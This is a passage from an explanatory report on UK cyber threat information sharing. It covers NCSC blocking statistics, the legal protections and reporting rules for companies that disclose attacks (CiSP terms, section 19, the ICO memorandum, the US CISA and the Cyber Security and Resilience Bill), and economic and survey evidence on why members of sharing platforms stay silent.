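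Security on Screen's *Almost one billion attempts to access malicious sites blocked* (2025), which reproduces an NCSC press release, reports early results of almost a billion blocked attempts in less than a year. The figures came from the NCSC and BT, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced them on 3 December 2025. Computer Weekly's *BT has now blocked over a billion clicks to malicious websites* cites NCSC figures showing that BT and its mobile network EE had passed a billion by April 2026. The programme as a whole then covered 46 million mobile users and 12 million fixed-line subscribers.

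These numbers show that the service operates on a huge scale, but they are poor evidence of how much harm it prevents. One person may account for several blocked attempts by clicking on the same link repeatedly, and many people who reach a fake shop close the page without buying anything. The figures also don't show how many of the blocks depended on secret intelligence. The release mentions fake shops, phishing sites and links in emails that the public had forwarded to the NCSC, all of which can be found without an intelligence agency. The secret feeds may account for a tiny share of the blocks and still matter more than the rest if they stop a state's attack on a power company.

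DNS blocking also has technical gaps. It doesn't cover devices that use another company's DNS service, as those on many corporate networks do, and it doesn't stop a malicious program that contacts a numerical address directly. The group in the water example had chosen an address, so a list of domain names would not have stopped it. A company that the service protects may also never find out that one of its machines tried to reach a hostile site, which its engineers would want to know. A company that needs to investigate an intrusion as well as block it would do better to have Early Warning too.

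### What industry told Parliament

The Joint Committee's 2018 report found that the NCSC was making progress in working with infrastructure companies and regulators after some early tensions, but it recorded complaints about how much intelligence the centre shared and how quickly. The Financial Conduct Authority, the financial regulator, said that the government tended to "overclassify" information and could be too slow to release material that might prevent significant harm. Smith said that the water sector did not have enough information to understand why the government called it a "low threat" sector. ADS, the aerospace and defence trade body, wanted clearer communication about the risks to each industry.

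The report also attributes to Chris Johnson, a computer scientist, the suggestion that information flowed one way, from industry into the NCSC, but his own wording was more careful. In *Written Evidence from UK Computing Research Committee*, he wrote that senior NCSC staff with an intelligence background found it hard to share appropriate information with outsiders, which led to "claims" of one-way traffic. He added that things were changing, though "old habits die hard". Johnson helped to chair an NCSC steering group on industrial control systems, so he knew the centre first-hand, but he was reporting an impression rather than a measurement.

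Other witnesses' evidence makes it hard to believe that information flowed only one way. Water companies had received the private version of the Russian alert, and Network Rail was getting more than it could read. Five years later the security company NCC Group called the NCSC "the envy of the world" and praised its formal information exchanges between infrastructure companies. NCC Group works with the centre and was asking the government to keep funding it properly, so it was not a neutral judge. The complaints and the praise are compatible, because companies seem to have received plenty of technical advice but much less explanation of who might attack them and why. Technical indicators may be easier to release than that explanation, which would roughly account for the difference.

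Emily Taylor of the think tank Chatham House thought the problem lay in the NCSC's position inside GCHQ. GCHQ's main job is to gather intelligence and keep it private, while the NCSC has to turn a sanitised version into help for companies, so Taylor recommended formally separating the two. The argument against separation is that the NCSC gets its up-to-date intelligence and much of its expertise from being inside GCHQ. A separate centre would still need GCHQ's permission to release anything secret, and might have less influence over GCHQ's decision. It would probably be more open in manner but not have much more information to share. The Joint Committee set out both sides and did not recommend separation.

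Ministers' answers at the June 2018 hearing help to explain why officials restrict facts that look harmless. The Joint Committee asked David Lidington, the minister responsible for the cyber security strategy, for more detail on how the government was spending its £1.9 billion. Lidington conceded that some of that detail might not merit the highest classification, but argued that enemies could subtract each published item from the total and work out what the rest might be spent on. This argument could justify withholding almost any fact, since almost any fact narrows down the rest. Minutes later Martin gave the committee the NCSC's own budget, which was £158 million in 2016–17 and due to reach £285 million by 2021.

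Martin called information sharing the "great disappointment" of western cyber security over the previous ten years, outside finance. The NCSC had to find out why, Martin said, and "either fix it or get out of that". Martin said banks had done better partly because they did not compete with one another on security, and did not name classification as the cause of the problem. Banks and water companies were under the same secrecy rules, so over-classification can't be the whole explanation.

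The committee considered secrecy again in its inquiry into the 2025 National Security Strategy. In its March 2026 report, it accepted that ministers must avoid giving sensitive information to adversaries, but told them to "avoid being unduly opaque" and to review how they consulted industry. It also said that the government needed to tell private infrastructure operators more clearly what it expected of them. In its reply, which the Joint Committee published in June 2026, the government described its approach as "transparent by default". Its main example was the National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment of the dangers facing the country, which leaves out a few highly sensitive areas. The government pointed companies to guidance, training and Early Warning for help with cyber security.

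The register is an example of declassification, but it covers risks to the whole country. A water company can learn from it that the government takes cyber attacks on infrastructure seriously. The company would probably still need somebody with clearance to find out why officials rate the threat to its own sector as they do, which is what Smith wanted to know in 2018.

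## Protecting firms that tell the government about attacks

An engineer at the bank in the earlier example could post the intruder's address on CiSP in a few minutes, but the bank's lawyers would probably want more time. The file server may hold customers' personal details and documents that suppliers sent in confidence, and the bank may have broken the law by failing to update its remote-access system. No single UK statute protects a company in this position, so it has to rely on CiSP's contract, a section of a counter-terrorism law, GCHQ's exemption from freedom-of-information requests and an understanding between two public bodies.

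### Wrong or leaked information

A company can harm others by sharing incorrect information. Suppose a bank's engineer misreads a log and posts the address of a harmless server. Hundreds of members block it, and a florist whose online shop runs on that server loses a week's orders. Hosting companies often put many customers' sites on one address, so a mistake like this can easily hurt businesses that have nothing to do with the attack.

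Under version 5.0 of CiSP's Terms and Conditions, members took information from each other "as is", with no promise that it was right, and other clauses excluded liability for it. A power company that blocked the address and cut off one of its own suppliers would therefore have had little ground for complaint against the bank. The rule suited warnings that were useful only if they arrived early, since an engineer who had to guarantee every address would wait until the attacker had moved on. But it left readers to check what they received, and many of CiSP's later members had little skill at that.

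Those terms can't stop the florist from suing, because it never agreed to them. But its claim would probably fail, because English courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss caused by a stranger's carelessness. A company wrongly named in a post as the source of an attack might do better with a claim for defamation, but the law gives some protection to people who pass on a warning in good faith to others with a proper interest in it.

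Leaks are harder to handle by contract. If a member shows the bank's post to a journalist, that member has broken the platform's rules, but the bank's customers can still sue the bank over the intrusion. They may be able to use the post as evidence, because it records what the bank knew and when. A company can usually keep its lawyers' advice out of court, but an account it has sent to thousands of other organisations has no such protection.

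### Information that belongs to somebody else

Much of what a victim knows about an attack is covered by confidentiality agreements with other companies. For example, a bank's contract with its software supplier may forbid it to reveal flaws in the product, and the NCSC may need to know about exactly those flaws.

Section 19 of the *Counter-Terrorism Act 2008* removes this obstacle when the recipient is GCHQ. It allows any person to disclose information to an intelligence service for the purpose of that service's functions. The disclosure does not breach a duty of confidence or "any other restriction on the disclosure of information (however imposed)", which is wide enough to cover a contract clause. This applies to the NCSC because it is legally part of GCHQ, whose functions include advising organisations on how to protect their information. The bank may therefore send the NCSC the supplier's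 confidential documents, and the supplier would have no claim for breach of confidence under UK law.

The section permits companies to disclose information but does not require them to, so the NCSC can't use it to demand anything. The protection also depends on the purpose of the disclosure. The *Information Disclosure Guide*, an internal manual of the tax authority HMRC, allows staff to release information under section 19 if the intelligence service gives a basic explanation of why it needs it. A cautious company could reasonably ask the NCSC for the same.

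Under section 20, a disclosure must not breach data protection law or the prohibitions in most parts of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which governs interception and surveillance. A telecoms company therefore can't treat section 19 as a general licence to hand GCHQ its customers' calls and messages.

Another limit probably mattered more for CiSP. Section 19 covers what a company tells an intelligence service, but a post on the platform also goes to other companies. The bank may tell the NCSC about the flaw in its supplier's product, but it would need the supplier's permission, or some other legal ground, to tell the power company. GCHQ may disclose information for the proper discharge of its functions, so the safest route is for the bank to report the flaw to the NCSC, which can then warn everybody else without naming the bank. This takes longer than a post, and it relies on the NCSC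 to pass on warnings that members were supposed to share directly.

The Act's definition of the intelligence services covers only MI5, the Secret Intelligence Service and GCHQ. For its first three years, CiSP belonged to the Cabinet Office and then to CERT-UK, so it is at best unclear whether section 19 protected a company that posted confidential material in those years. GCHQ analysts worked in the Fusion Cell, which might have been enough for the protection to apply. The move to the NCSC in 2016 seems to have harmed the platform's focus, but it settled who was receiving the information.

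A company that uses the gateway also gives up some control over the information it shares. GCHQ may use information it obtained for one function in any of its others, including gathering foreign intelligence, and may disclose it for criminal proceedings. This may not bother a British bank, but it could be a serious concern for a cloud company with customers in countries that GCHQ spies on. A UK statute won't necessarily protect the company if one of those customers sues in a foreign court.

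### Competitors in the same group

Competition law forbids rivals from coordinating their conduct, and companies can break it just by exchanging information about their future prices. A competition authority might therefore take an interest in a Secret Group of six banks. For this reason, CiSP's terms restricted members to sharing technical detail and barred them from sharing information about prices, sales and strategy.

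Most threat information passes this test, since a rival cannot learn what a bank charges for a mortgage from a malicious address. The difficult cases concern the consequences of an attack. A supermarket that has lost its ordering system might want to tell other supermarkets that its online shop will be closed for three weeks. This would help them judge how serious the attack was, but it would also help them decide how much extra stock to buy. Or six banks might discover that they all use the same careless supplier. They can safely tell one another about the flaw, but if they agree to drop the supplier together, they may have organised a boycott, so each would do better to decide alone.

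The platform's terms reduced the risk that companies would break competition law, but could not make a breach lawful. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces that law, is not a party to the platform's contract, and companies do not get a general exemption just because a government agency hosts their conversation.

### Publication and personal data

Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone may ask a public authority for information it holds. The Act does not apply to GCHQ, so a journalist can't use it to get the bank's report from the NCSC. Section 23 of the Act also protects copies the NCSC has passed on. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, confirmed this in its *Memorandum of Understanding* with the NCSC (2023). The memorandum treats anything the NCSC supplies to the ICO, directly or indirectly, and anything that relates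 to the NCSC as exempt from such requests.

If the bank sends its own account straight to a regulator, the account did not come from the NCSC, so the bank may have to rely on weaker exemptions. One example is the exemption for commercial interests, under which officials must weigh the public interest in releasing the information. According to the ICO memorandum, NCSC material only "may" be exempt under other information laws, such as the Environmental Information Regulations, which could matter to a water company.

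Data protection law applies whichever route the bank chooses. A phishing email contains the recipient's name, and even an internet address can count as personal data if somebody can link it to an individual. The law allows a company to use and share personal data for a legitimate interest if this is necessary and people's own interests don't outweigh it. The UK GDPR's introductory text names network security as such an interest. The bank can usually share the attacker's internet address and the program's fingerprint on this basis. It would find it very hard to justify releasing the customer file that the intruder copied, because hardly any defender would need it.

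A bank that has been attacked faces more legal risk from the intrusion itself than from sharing information about it. A company that loses personal data has to tell the ICO within 72 hours, unless the loss is unlikely to harm anyone. If the company's security was inadequate, the ICO can fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### What the regulator learns

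A company that has been attacked may wonder whether asking the NCSC for help means reporting itself to the ICO. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) compared dealing with both bodies during an incident to serving two masters. The two bodies had addressed this worry once before. ITPro's *NCSC will no longer flag security breaches to data regulator* quotes an assurance that the NCSC would never pass specific information to a regulator "without first seeking the consent of the victim". Read literally, that left open what would happen if the victim refused.

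John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, and Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, signed a memorandum on 12 September 2023. Under paragraph 21, the NCSC will not give the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) information from an organisation it is helping with an incident without that organisation's consent. If the NCSC thinks the law may require the organisation to report to the ICO, it will remind the organisation of its obligations, but it will not give an opinion on whether the duty applies or make the report itself.

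The memorandum is only a statement of intent, and the companies it is meant to reassure are not parties to it. But the rule on consent also has some basis in statute. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, the Director of GCHQ must ensure that the agency discloses information only as far as its functions require, or for criminal proceedings. The NCSC and the ICO agreed that passing on a victim's information without consent "may" breach this duty. A future head of the NCSC who wanted to drop the rule would therefore still have to explain why GCHQ's functions required telling the ICO.

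Information passes much more easily from the ICO to the NCSC than the other way. The ICO may give the NCSC details of incidents at named organisations, and it encourages victims of nationally significant attacks to contact the NCSC. It also forwards the incident reports that digital companies must make under the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, the existing security rules for essential services and some online services.

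The rule on consent has a drawback for the public. Even if the NCSC knows that thieves have taken thousands of people's records and suspects that the company has not told the ICO, it will only remind the company to do so. The justification is that if the NCSC reported companies that called it, fewer would soon do so, and it could not help those that stayed silent or the people whose records they hold. This is plausible, but nobody can measure how many fewer companies would call without the rule.

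The wording also has a gap, because it protects information that the NCSC gets from an organisation it is engaged with "due to a cyber incident". If Early Warning finds an out-of-date system at a company that nobody has attacked yet, paragraph 21 doesn't clearly apply, and the NCSC's standard online terms allow it to share such information with other public bodies for its statutory purposes. GCHQ's general duty would still restrict what the NCSC could tell the ICO, but the company would have no specific promise to rely on.

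Victims may get some credit for seeking help. In the memorandum, the ICO agreed to publicise that it looks favourably on victims of nationally significant incidents who report to the NCSC and work with it. It also agreed to consider whether it could be more specific about the effect on fines. Engagement with the NCSC was one of several reasons why the ICO later reduced its proposed fine for Advanced, a software supplier to the NHS, from £6.09 million to £3.07 million. The fine, issued in March 2025, was over a ransomware attack in 2022. This should encourage other victims, but it doesn't show how much contacting the NCSC would reduce a fine.

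The National Crime Agency later signed a similar memorandum with the ICO, which the ICO announced on 10 September 2024, according to the National Law Review's *The UK ICO and UK National Crime Agency Sign Cyber Security Memorandum* (2024). The law firm Slaughter and May said that organisations often worried about what the two bodies told each other, and that parts of the memorandum were nearly identical to the NCSC's.

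### The American shield

The United States dealt with most of these fears in one statute, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies that share indicators or defensive measures for a cyber security purpose. If a company follows the Act's rules, nobody can sue it for sharing them. Before sharing, it has to remove any personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat. To keep the protection when sharing with the federal government, it generally has to use a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security.

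| The company's fear | In the UK | Under the US Act |
|---|---|---|
| A lawsuit over what it shared | Platform terms restrict claims by members but not by outsiders | Nobody can sue over sharing that follows the Act's rules |
| Breach of confidence | Section 19 protects disclosure to GCHQ | The bar on lawsuits also covers sharing between companies |
| Competition law | Platform terms keep members to technical detail | Exemption for exchanging threat information, though price-fixing remains illegal |
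| Publication | GCHQ is outside the Freedom of Information Act | Exemption from federal and state disclosure laws |
| Personal data | Data protection law applies in full | The company must remove personal details it knows to be irrelevant |
| Punishment by a regulator | The NCSC needs the victim's consent before telling the ICO | Governments may not use shared indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities |

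The biggest practical difference is in sharing between companies. An American bank can send an indicator to a power company with the same protection it would have if it told the government, whereas section 19 protects a British bank only for the copy it sends to GCHQ. Neither country protects the bank from its customers' claims over the intrusion itself. The American protection also covers only indicators and defensive measures, not everything a victim might say about its own failings.

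The American protection is also temporary. Congress set the Act to expire after ten years and let it lapse on 30 September 2025. It revived the Act in November, but only until 30 January 2026, and later extended it to 30 September 2026. A company sharing information after that date would need to check whether Congress had renewed the Act again. Section 19 is less generous but has no expiry date, which is useful to a company deciding whether to build a sharing system it will use for years.

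A British copy of the Act probably would not have saved CiSP. When Ciaran Martin called information sharing the great disappointment of western cyber security in June 2018, American companies had had legal protection for two and a half years. Martin was speaking broadly and was not measuring the Act's effect. Still, if fear of lawsuits had been the main obstacle, the United States would probably have stood out after removing it.

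### Whether reporting should be compulsory

All these protections encourage companies to report attacks but leave the decision to them. On 8 July 2025, two heads of the NCSC discussed with a subcommittee of MPs what the law should require of companies.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's current chief executive, was asked what extra powers the centre needed. He replied that it was "really important" that the NCSC had no powers over companies, according to a transcript published by Beyond the Vote, a website that reproduces parliamentary records. He argued that companies shared information with the NCSC because they knew it was not acting as a regulator. The chief executive of a telecoms company had told him that a conversation with a regulator would be very different: "I would have two lawyers with me". Horne later clarified that the centre does have GCHQ's powers to gather intelligence on adversaries.

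The anecdote is believable, although it comes from one executive, by way of an official with an interest in keeping the NCSC as it is. It is a good reason not to make the NCSC a regulator, but it doesn't show that companies should be free to tell nobody about attacks, and Horne did not claim that it did. When an MP asked whether leaving enforcement to each sector's own regulator would limit accountability, Horne defended that approach, crediting the financial regulator and its rules with driving a "step change" in the big banks' security over the previous decade. Horne also described the government's planned cyber security law as an important step. Water companies had told Horne that they spent too little on security because their regulator fixed the prices that funded it, a problem that goodwill can do little to solve.

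Martin, who ran the NCSC before Cameron and had since moved to the University of Oxford, told the MPs in another Beyond the Vote transcript that "the incentives are all wrong". Every organisation has a legal incentive to protect personal data from theft, Martin said, but the law does not encourage them in the same way to keep critical services running. Martin gave the example of the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service. The whole system for scheduling care collapsed, but the authority in charge had not broken any rule until the criminals released some medical data four days later.

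Martin was not discussing reporting, but his point applies to it. A company's lawyers will pay most attention to whatever can lead to a fine. If that is the loss of personal data, they will spend the first hours after an attack finding out which records were lost, while the NCSC may be more concerned with how the intruder got in and who could be attacked next. At the same hearing, the MP Alison Griffiths cited a finding by the law firm Linklaters that regulators had not punished any company for breaching cyber regulations in any of 99 incidents reported up to 2024. Horne agreed with Griffiths that the rules' focus on data was one problem.

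The two men therefore disagree less than their positions suggest. Martin also described the British system as generally cooperative, and did not think the UK needed to copy Australia, where the government can take over part of a private company's response to a serious incident. Both would keep the NCSC in a helping role, alongside regulators with stronger rules on keeping services running. It is harder to say whether companies will still talk freely to the NCSC once they know a regulator will hear about the same incident.

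James Babbage of the National Crime Agency told the MPs that the sooner investigators know about an attack, the sooner they can pursue evidence and warn other potential victims. He wanted companies, and the specialists they hire to help, to routinely report attacks to the police quickly. He accepted that a single report to every body might not be practical, because a company might decide to tell them at different times. A purely voluntary system can't guarantee quick reports, and it probably works worst with the companies that are most embarrassed.

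### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would expand the 2018 NIS rules. Under the timetable set out in Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), a regulated organisation would have to send a first notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of a qualifying incident, identifying itself, the affected service and the incident. A fuller report on the incident's nature and consequences would follow within 72 hours. Both the regulator and the NCSC would receive the notifications.

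Suppose a company that runs computer systems for 300 others finds an intruder in its network at noon on Monday. Under current law, it might call the NCSC that afternoon, and it could rely on the rule about consent while it worked out what else it had to report. Under the Bill, the ICO and the NCSC would both have the basic facts by noon on Tuesday and the fuller report by noon on Thursday. The company would then have to identify the customers probably harmed by the incident, tell them about it, and keep them informed.

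For incidents like this, the NCSC's promise not to tell the ICO would lose much of its value, because the ICO would already know. Information the company gave the NCSC beyond the required reports would matter more, because the first notification is too brief to help another company defend itself. An analyst would want the malicious addresses, a copy of the program and an honest account of how the intruder got in, preferably by phone on the first day. The NCSC would benefit from knowing whom to ring, but Horne's telecoms executive would now have a reason to bring the two lawyers.

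Firms' protection would depend heavily on what the NCSC could pass on. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Second sitting) Debate* records the evidence that regulators gave MPs in February 2026. Natalie Black of Ofcom said that it was too hard for regulators to share information with one another and with the NCSC, and welcomed the Bill's new legal gateways and the 24-hour reports to the NCSC. Ian Hulme of the ICO said that the current regulations were "a bit of a barrier". Better sharing among officials would help the NCSC connect attacks on different sectors, which was the purpose of the Fusion Cell. But if a company believes that what it tells the NCSC can reach its regulator through these gateways, it will say less. The NCSC and the regulators could reduce this effect by restating the rule on consent for everything outside the compulsory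 reports.

The Bill would also cover significant incidents that compromise a system's security without immediately disrupting a service, which could matter a great deal for infrastructure. Martin described Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation in which intruders placed what some have called digital booby-traps in critical systems for possible later use. A power company that finds such an intruder has lost no service and perhaps no personal data. It might prefer to remove the intruder quietly, and then other power companies would not know to check their own systems.

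Companies may find it hard to know where to report. The MP David Chadwick feared that 14 parallel reporting systems could hide a coordinated attack, and Hulme agreed that consolidating them needed exploring. Another MP, Ben Spencer, said Amazon had told the committee that it already answered to four regulators on cyber security. Black thought an annual report from regulators to the NCSC would help bring their findings together, though a yearly summary would not help during an attack.

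The government has made some concessions to concerns about where the information might go. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that ministers promised in October 2026 to limit international sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). They also tabled an amendment to help the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring.

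In early December 2026 the Bill was still not law. Alexander Martin reported in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026) that it had been in development for more than five years and that the House of Lords had defeated the government on it twice in October. Peers wanted regular reviews of the legislation and a register of foreign powers that threaten British cyber security. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take up the Commons' changes on 7 December. MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026) describes how companies' duties will be phased in after the Bill passes, with consultation on the technical thresholds.

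Most organisations would remain outside the new duties. A House of Lords committee said in November that the Bill's scope was limited, and critics have noted that it leaves out most of the public sector. Banks already report incidents to financial regulators, and ordinary supermarkets and manufacturers are not in the regulated sectors. Ciaran Martin explained that food retailers would be hard to add because the sector is critical but no single company in it is. If an intruder gets into a supermarket's ordering system next year without taking any personal data, it will still be largely up to the supermarket whether to tell the NCSC.

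## Whether members contribute and whether sharing helps

Legal protection removes some reasons not to share information about an attack, but people still need an incentive to share it. An engineer who has just dealt with an intrusion must write it up, get a manager's approval and answer questions afterwards, mostly for the benefit of people at other companies.

### Why a member might stay silent

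Suppose ten companies form a sharing group. Each post leaves its author worse off by 3 units, through staff time and the risk of embarrassment, and each of the other nine companies better off by 1. The group as a whole gains 6 (9 minus 3), but the author doesn't post because it would lose by doing so.

If all ten members posted once, each would lose 3 and gain 9, for a net gain of 6. A member that kept quiet while the others posted would do better, because it would gain 9 and lose nothing. If all ten reason this way, nobody posts and nobody gains anything. This is the problem of free riding, which means using what others share without contributing.

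Reading posts without contributing does not harm other members, who lose out only when someone with useful information doesn't share it. Some silent members have little to offer, such as a small manufacturer that rarely sees an attack before the banks do. *Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing*, a survey of the research by Wagner, Mahbub and colleagues (2019), reports that organisations commonly hold back because they think they have nothing worth sharing and fear that competitors will use the information against them. A platform with many silent members may still be working well, provided that members who see new attacks post about them.

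Anonymity reduces the author's loss from posting. If the risk of embarrassment accounts for 2 of the 3 units lost, an anonymous post still leaves the author 1 unit worse off, so anonymity alone would persuade only companies with some other reason to post.

Expert help can give members a reason to post. An analyst might reply to a post by explaining what the malicious program does and how to remove it. Members who stayed silent would not get this help for their own networks, even if they had the same problem. If the author would otherwise lose 3 by posting, help worth 4 leaves a gain of 1. CiSP's Fusion Cell could help even anonymous authors, because its analysts could see who had written each post.

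| Arrangement | Author | Other nine members | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named post, nothing in return | −3 | +9 | +6 |
| Anonymous post that readers fully trust | −1 | +9 | +8 |
| Anonymous post that readers half trust | −1 | +4.5 | +3.5 |
| Named post, with expert help worth 4 | +1 | +9 | +10 |
| Anonymous post that readers half trust, with the same help | +3 | +4.5 | +7.5 |

The numbers are invented and leave out the cost of the analysts' time, but they illustrate why help matters so much. Posting benefits the author only in the last two rows. In the first three, a self-interested author would not write the post, so the group would not get the gain shown.

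The help must also depend on posting if it is to encourage members to contribute. The Royal Gibraltar Police told local businesses that CiSP membership brought early warnings and free network monitoring reports tailored to each organisation. Members who never posted received these too, so they were a reason to join but not to contribute.

### What an inactivity rule can do

A group can also threaten to expel members that don't contribute. Suppose each of the ten companies must post once a month or leave. If the other nine all post, membership is worth 9 a month, which is more than the 3 it costs to post. If only two others post, membership is worth 2, and a sensible company leaves. The threat works only when at least four others are posting, so it can keep a group active but can't revive one that has gone quiet. The rule may also produce worthless posts, since a company can meet its quota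 by copying an indicator from a public list.

CiSP's rule on inactive accounts required much less. If logging in lowers a member's payoff by 0.1, a member of the busy group that logs in but stays silent keeps 8.9 of its 9, and one that also posts keeps 5.9. Posting still leaves a member 3 worse off than silence, as before. The rule made the platform safer, but there is no reason to expect it to make members post more.

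Wagner and colleagues mention that FI-ISAC, an information-sharing group for financial institutions, is stricter and may exclude members that miss three meetings in a row. Attending isn't contributing either, but it is awkward to say nothing to the same few people month after month, and they can stop helping a company that only listens.

This kind of pressure weakens as a group grows. Everyone in a group of ten knows who never contributes, but hardly anybody would have noticed among the 5,500 organisations that CiSP had by 2019. If 1,000 companies can use a post, its value to them rises to 1,000, while the author's loss stays at 3, or increases because more people could leak it.

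### What the economic models add

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) presents a mathematical model of sharing between companies. In the model, a company that receives information from others can reach the same level of security for less money, so sharing could make every company better off. Without some extra incentive, however, each tries to rely on the others' spending and withholds its own information. Companies that share also spend less on their own security, which under some conditions leaves them less secure than before. A government therefore can't assume that more sharing will strengthen defences.

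Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, added competition for customers. In their model, a company that shares more has a reason to spend more on security, and vice versa. They also found that sharing is worth more in industries where customers can easily switch between rivals' products. This is surprising, because companies often cite competitors as a reason not to share. The finding fits Ciaran Martin's observation that information sharing had disappointed everywhere except in finance, though banks also have strong regulators and a long history of fighting fraud together.

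The two models differ on whether sharing replaces a company's own spending or encourages it, because they rest on different assumptions about the market. Neither is evidence of how British companies behave. In both models, companies left to themselves may share less than would be best for all of them, which supports publicly funding a platform and analysts.

### The reasons companies give

Surveys suggest that many companies are more willing to receive threat information than to share it. FedScoop's *Industry eager to receive, hesitant to share cyber threat data* describes a survey of 500 security professionals by McAfee Labs, part of a company that sells security software. Of the respondents, 91% were interested in shared intelligence, but only 42% actively took part in sharing schemes. More than a third hesitated to share even if they would get something back.

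Free riding alone doesn't easily explain the last figure, because a company that is only protecting its own interests should be tempted by a fair exchange. *Practical Cyber Threat Intelligence in the UK Energy Sector* similarly argues that some organisations are happy to pay a central supplier for intelligence, so getting it for free can't be their only motive.

Non-participants gave McAfee more mundane reasons. According to The Paypers' *Only 42 percent of infosec pros use shared threat intelligence*, 54% cited company policy, 24% industry regulations and 24% a lack of information. Only 21% worried that others would link the shared data to them or their organisation, so anonymity would address a worry of about one non-participant in five. The true share may be higher, because fear of exposure is probably one reason companies adopt policies against sharing, but engineers whose employers forbid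 posting still couldn't post anonymously.

The work involved can also discourage sharing. Wagner and colleagues cite a 2014 survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which 39% of participants said slow, manual processes kept them from participating fully in exchanges, and 24% said such processes kept them from sharing at all. An analyst may have to copy addresses out of a spreadsheet, check them and rewrite the explanation for outsiders. Software that automates these steps saves the analyst work without hiding anyone's name, but it works much better for a list of addresses than for an account of how an intruder got in.

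Some of the embarrassment is personal. The security company Talion described interviews with university security staff in an article for UCISA, a British association for university IT departments. One person said that after an attack "you feel you have failed in some way", and staff said repeatedly that personal relationships made sharing much easier. Talion sells security services to such customers, but its account is plausible. Hiding the university's name from thousands of strangers doesn't help an engineer who is embarrassed in front of a manager, but a trusted friend at another university might.

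### Anonymity against trust

Anonymity can make a post easier to write but less useful. Suppose an anonymous member warns that attackers are exploiting a particular remote-access system and advises everybody to switch it off. A power company might act within the hour if it knew the warning came from a large bank's security team. But the author could also be a newcomer who has misread a log, in which case switching the system off would needlessly cut off the company's engineers. A reader who can't tell who wrote the warning will probably wait for confirmation, and the warning loses much of its value in the meantime.

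Anonymity makes it safer to share information but harder to judge whether to trust it. Murdoch and Leaver (2015) refer to this conflict in the title of *Anonymity vs. Trust in Cyber-Security Collaboration*. Slides about CiSP from the International Information Sharing Conference's *International Collaboration* (2017) list not knowing whom to trust with information and not knowing whose information to trust as worries.

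Practitioners care where information comes from. In *A Success Model for Cyber Threat Intelligence Management Platforms*, by Zibak, Sauerwein and Simpson (2021), a panel of 30 threat intelligence specialists agreed on seven measures of quality. These included provenance (the origin of the information), accuracy, relevance, reliability, timeliness and whether the recipient can act on the information. *Threat Intelligence Quality Dimensions for Research and Practice*, by the same researchers, cites several studies that found poor data quality to be among the most common barriers to effective sharing.

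In the table above, readers who half trust an anonymous post get 4.5 from it instead of 9. Anonymity halves the post's value to readers if the bank would otherwise have posted under its own name, but they gain 4.5 if it would otherwise have said nothing. A platform should therefore allow anonymous posts but keep named posts the norm, as CiSP's terms did.

How much trust anonymity loses also depends on the kind of post. A reader can test a malicious program's fingerprint by searching for the file and examining any copy that turns up, without knowing much about who posted it. A claim that a foreign intelligence service is preparing to attack water companies is much harder to test. Anonymity therefore suits indicators, such as fingerprints, better than judgements, which is unfortunate because companies most want anonymity when describing their own mistakes.

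A platform can reduce the conflict by vouching for an author without naming it. A description such as "a large UK bank, known to the NCSC for five years" would tell the power company most of what it needed, as would a note that a Fusion Cell analyst had spoken to the author and checked the file. The description has to be broad, because "a water company in Northern Ireland" would identify the author. Vouching gives the platform's operator more work and a great deal of responsibility, because readers will blame the operator if its checks are careless.

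The little experimental evidence suggests that people want both anonymity and information they can trust. In *Using trust and anonymity to expand the use of anonymizing systems*, Vance, Lowry and Wilson (2015) ran a simulation to test whether people were more willing to adopt a system if they believed it was anonymous and trusted its information. The results largely supported this. But people who are willing to adopt a system in an experiment may not be willing to tell competitors about a real intrusion.

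*Sharing Is Caring*, a study of open sharing, questions how much secrecy companies need. It reviews about a million items published between 2014 and 2022 on MISP, the tool for exchanging indicators, and argues that better design or simple removal of identifying details would weaken the confidentiality argument against sharing. This is encouraging for indicators, but it may apply less to the most sensitive incidents, because companies had already decided that the items in the sample were safe to release.

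### Members are not posts

There is good published evidence on how many members the CiSP platform has, but little on how much they post and almost none on how many attacks their posts have prevented.

The National Audit Office's *Update on the National Cyber Security Programme* (2014), by the body that examines public spending for Parliament, put CiSP at over 500 member organisations. Later counts show rapid growth:

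| Date | Organisations | Individual users | Users per organisation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Over 500 | Not given | – | National Audit Office |
| 2014 | 777 | 2,223 | 2.9 | Wagner and colleagues |
| November 2017 | 3,750 | 11,750 | 3.1 | International Information Sharing Conference |
| 2019 | About 5,500 | 15,571 | 2.8 | NCSC annual review |
| October 2023 | Not given | Over 17,000 | – | Murdoch |

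The two figures for 2014 probably come from different months. The number of users per organisation hardly changed between 2014 and 2019, so CiSP grew mainly by signing up more organisations rather than by adding users within existing ones. The 2017 slides gave the membership figures under the words "Proven success", but membership alone does not prove that the scheme succeeded.

Figures for active use are scarcer. The 2021 clean-up counted 11,000 active members and 14,775 unused accounts. The total of nearly 26,000 is well above those for 2019 and 2023, so the NCSC must have left some unused accounts out of its published membership figures or counted accounts differently from year to year. Murdoch's 17,000 may also include people who had stopped visiting. The clean-up was based on last login dates, so even the 11,000 were probably readers, and nobody has published how many of them posted.

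UKAuthority reported that CiSP's manager expected the clean-up to make active groups and new content easier to find, which suggests that old material had made them harder to find.

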